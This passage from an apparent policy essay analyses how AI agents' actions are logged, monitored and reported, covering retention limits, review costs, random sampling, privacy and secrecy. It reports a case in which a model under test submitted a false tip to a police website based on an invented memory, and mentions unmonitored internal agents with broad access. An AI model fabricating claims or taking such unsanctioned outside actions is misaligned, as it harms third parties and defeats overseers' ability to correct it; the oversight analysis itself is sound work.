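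The Philadelphia tip seems too minor to meet either law's definition. Even if it had qualified, Anthropic would have met a 15-day limit, because it told the police nine days after finding the tip. The legal deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, and almost nine tenths of the delay in this case came before that. Neither Act sets a deadline for a person or program to examine the logs, which a law would have to do to shorten that earlier delay.

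The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. The fourth break-in happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August. A company that deleted its logs after six months would probably have destroyed the evidence before anyone looked.

*Regulating AI Agents* points out that several companies usually share responsibility for one agent. One supplies the model, another builds the product and a third uses it, and disclosure duties don't ensure that anyone has all the information. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic had the full transcript because it had made the model and was also running the test. With a commercial agent, the model's supplier might see the text, the customer might see the result, and only the police would see the form arrive.

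Current products don't reliably fill the gap. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) examined public information about 30 widely used agents as they were around the end of 2025. For many of the agents sold to businesses, this information didn't show whether customers could monitor the individual steps of a run. Twelve agents offered no usage monitoring, or only notified users when they reached a usage limit. Some products may have better records than their public documents suggest, but a customer choosing an agent would have had the same public information.

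Monitoring can also miss agents inside a company that uses it. Anthropic lists automatic offline monitoring of its staff's use of Claude Code among its safeguards, but according to thezvi, the August 2026 risk report includes an instance of unmonitored agents with unrestricted access to sensitive resources.

### What reporting costs

Storage is the smallest cost, at least for text. An agent that acts every five seconds around the clock takes 17,280 actions a day. At 2 kilobytes per record, six months of records take up about 6 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. If the host also saves a 500-kilobyte screenshot with every action, the total rises to about 1.6 terabytes. That is affordable for one agent but not for a million.

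Reading takes far more time. If people had spent one minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's first scan flagged, the work would have taken about 153,000 hours, or roughly 80 years for one full-time employee. Five coding agents that each report every minute would send 300 reports an hour to the reviewer who can handle 12. Software therefore has to check frequent reports first, and it should alert people only when a report breaks a rule, contradicts the host's records or fails to arrive.

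Such software finds only what its designers tell it to look for, as the Philadelphia case shows. An overseer can partly make up for this by having people read a small random sample of the routine reports. If one report in 1,000 contains a kind of problem that the software ignores, people reading 50 random reports a day would find the first example after about 20 days on average. That is too slow to stop the act, but much faster than the ten weeks it took to find the false tip.

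Privacy is harder to deal with. A complete record of an email agent's work contains the owner's emails, those of everyone who wrote to them, and perhaps passwords. Storing such records in one place creates a target for thieves and gives whoever controls it a detailed view of other people's lives. Chan and colleagues raised concerns about privacy and concentrated power in 2024.

One compromise is to have agents report the type and recipient of each action, and to let reviewers read the content only after an alarm. For the false tip, "form submitted to a police website" would have been enough to raise an alarm, but a reviewer would have needed the text to see that the model had invented a memory. The compromise also works badly for leaks, because the harm lies in the content and the recipient may look ordinary.

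Companies also have reasons to keep reports secret. A plan or a list of permissions can reveal trade secrets or show an attacker what the agent can reach. Anthropic withheld the names of the affected organisations from its October report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It gave less detail about each case for the same reason. The public knows that the police were involved because the department identified itself.

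These objections apply much more strongly to publishing state reports than to sending them to whoever can stop the agent. A monitor inside the customer's network can read every report in full without any of them leaving the company. A regulator could then require proof that the monitor works, for instance by planting test incidents and timing the response. It would need the reports only after a serious failure.
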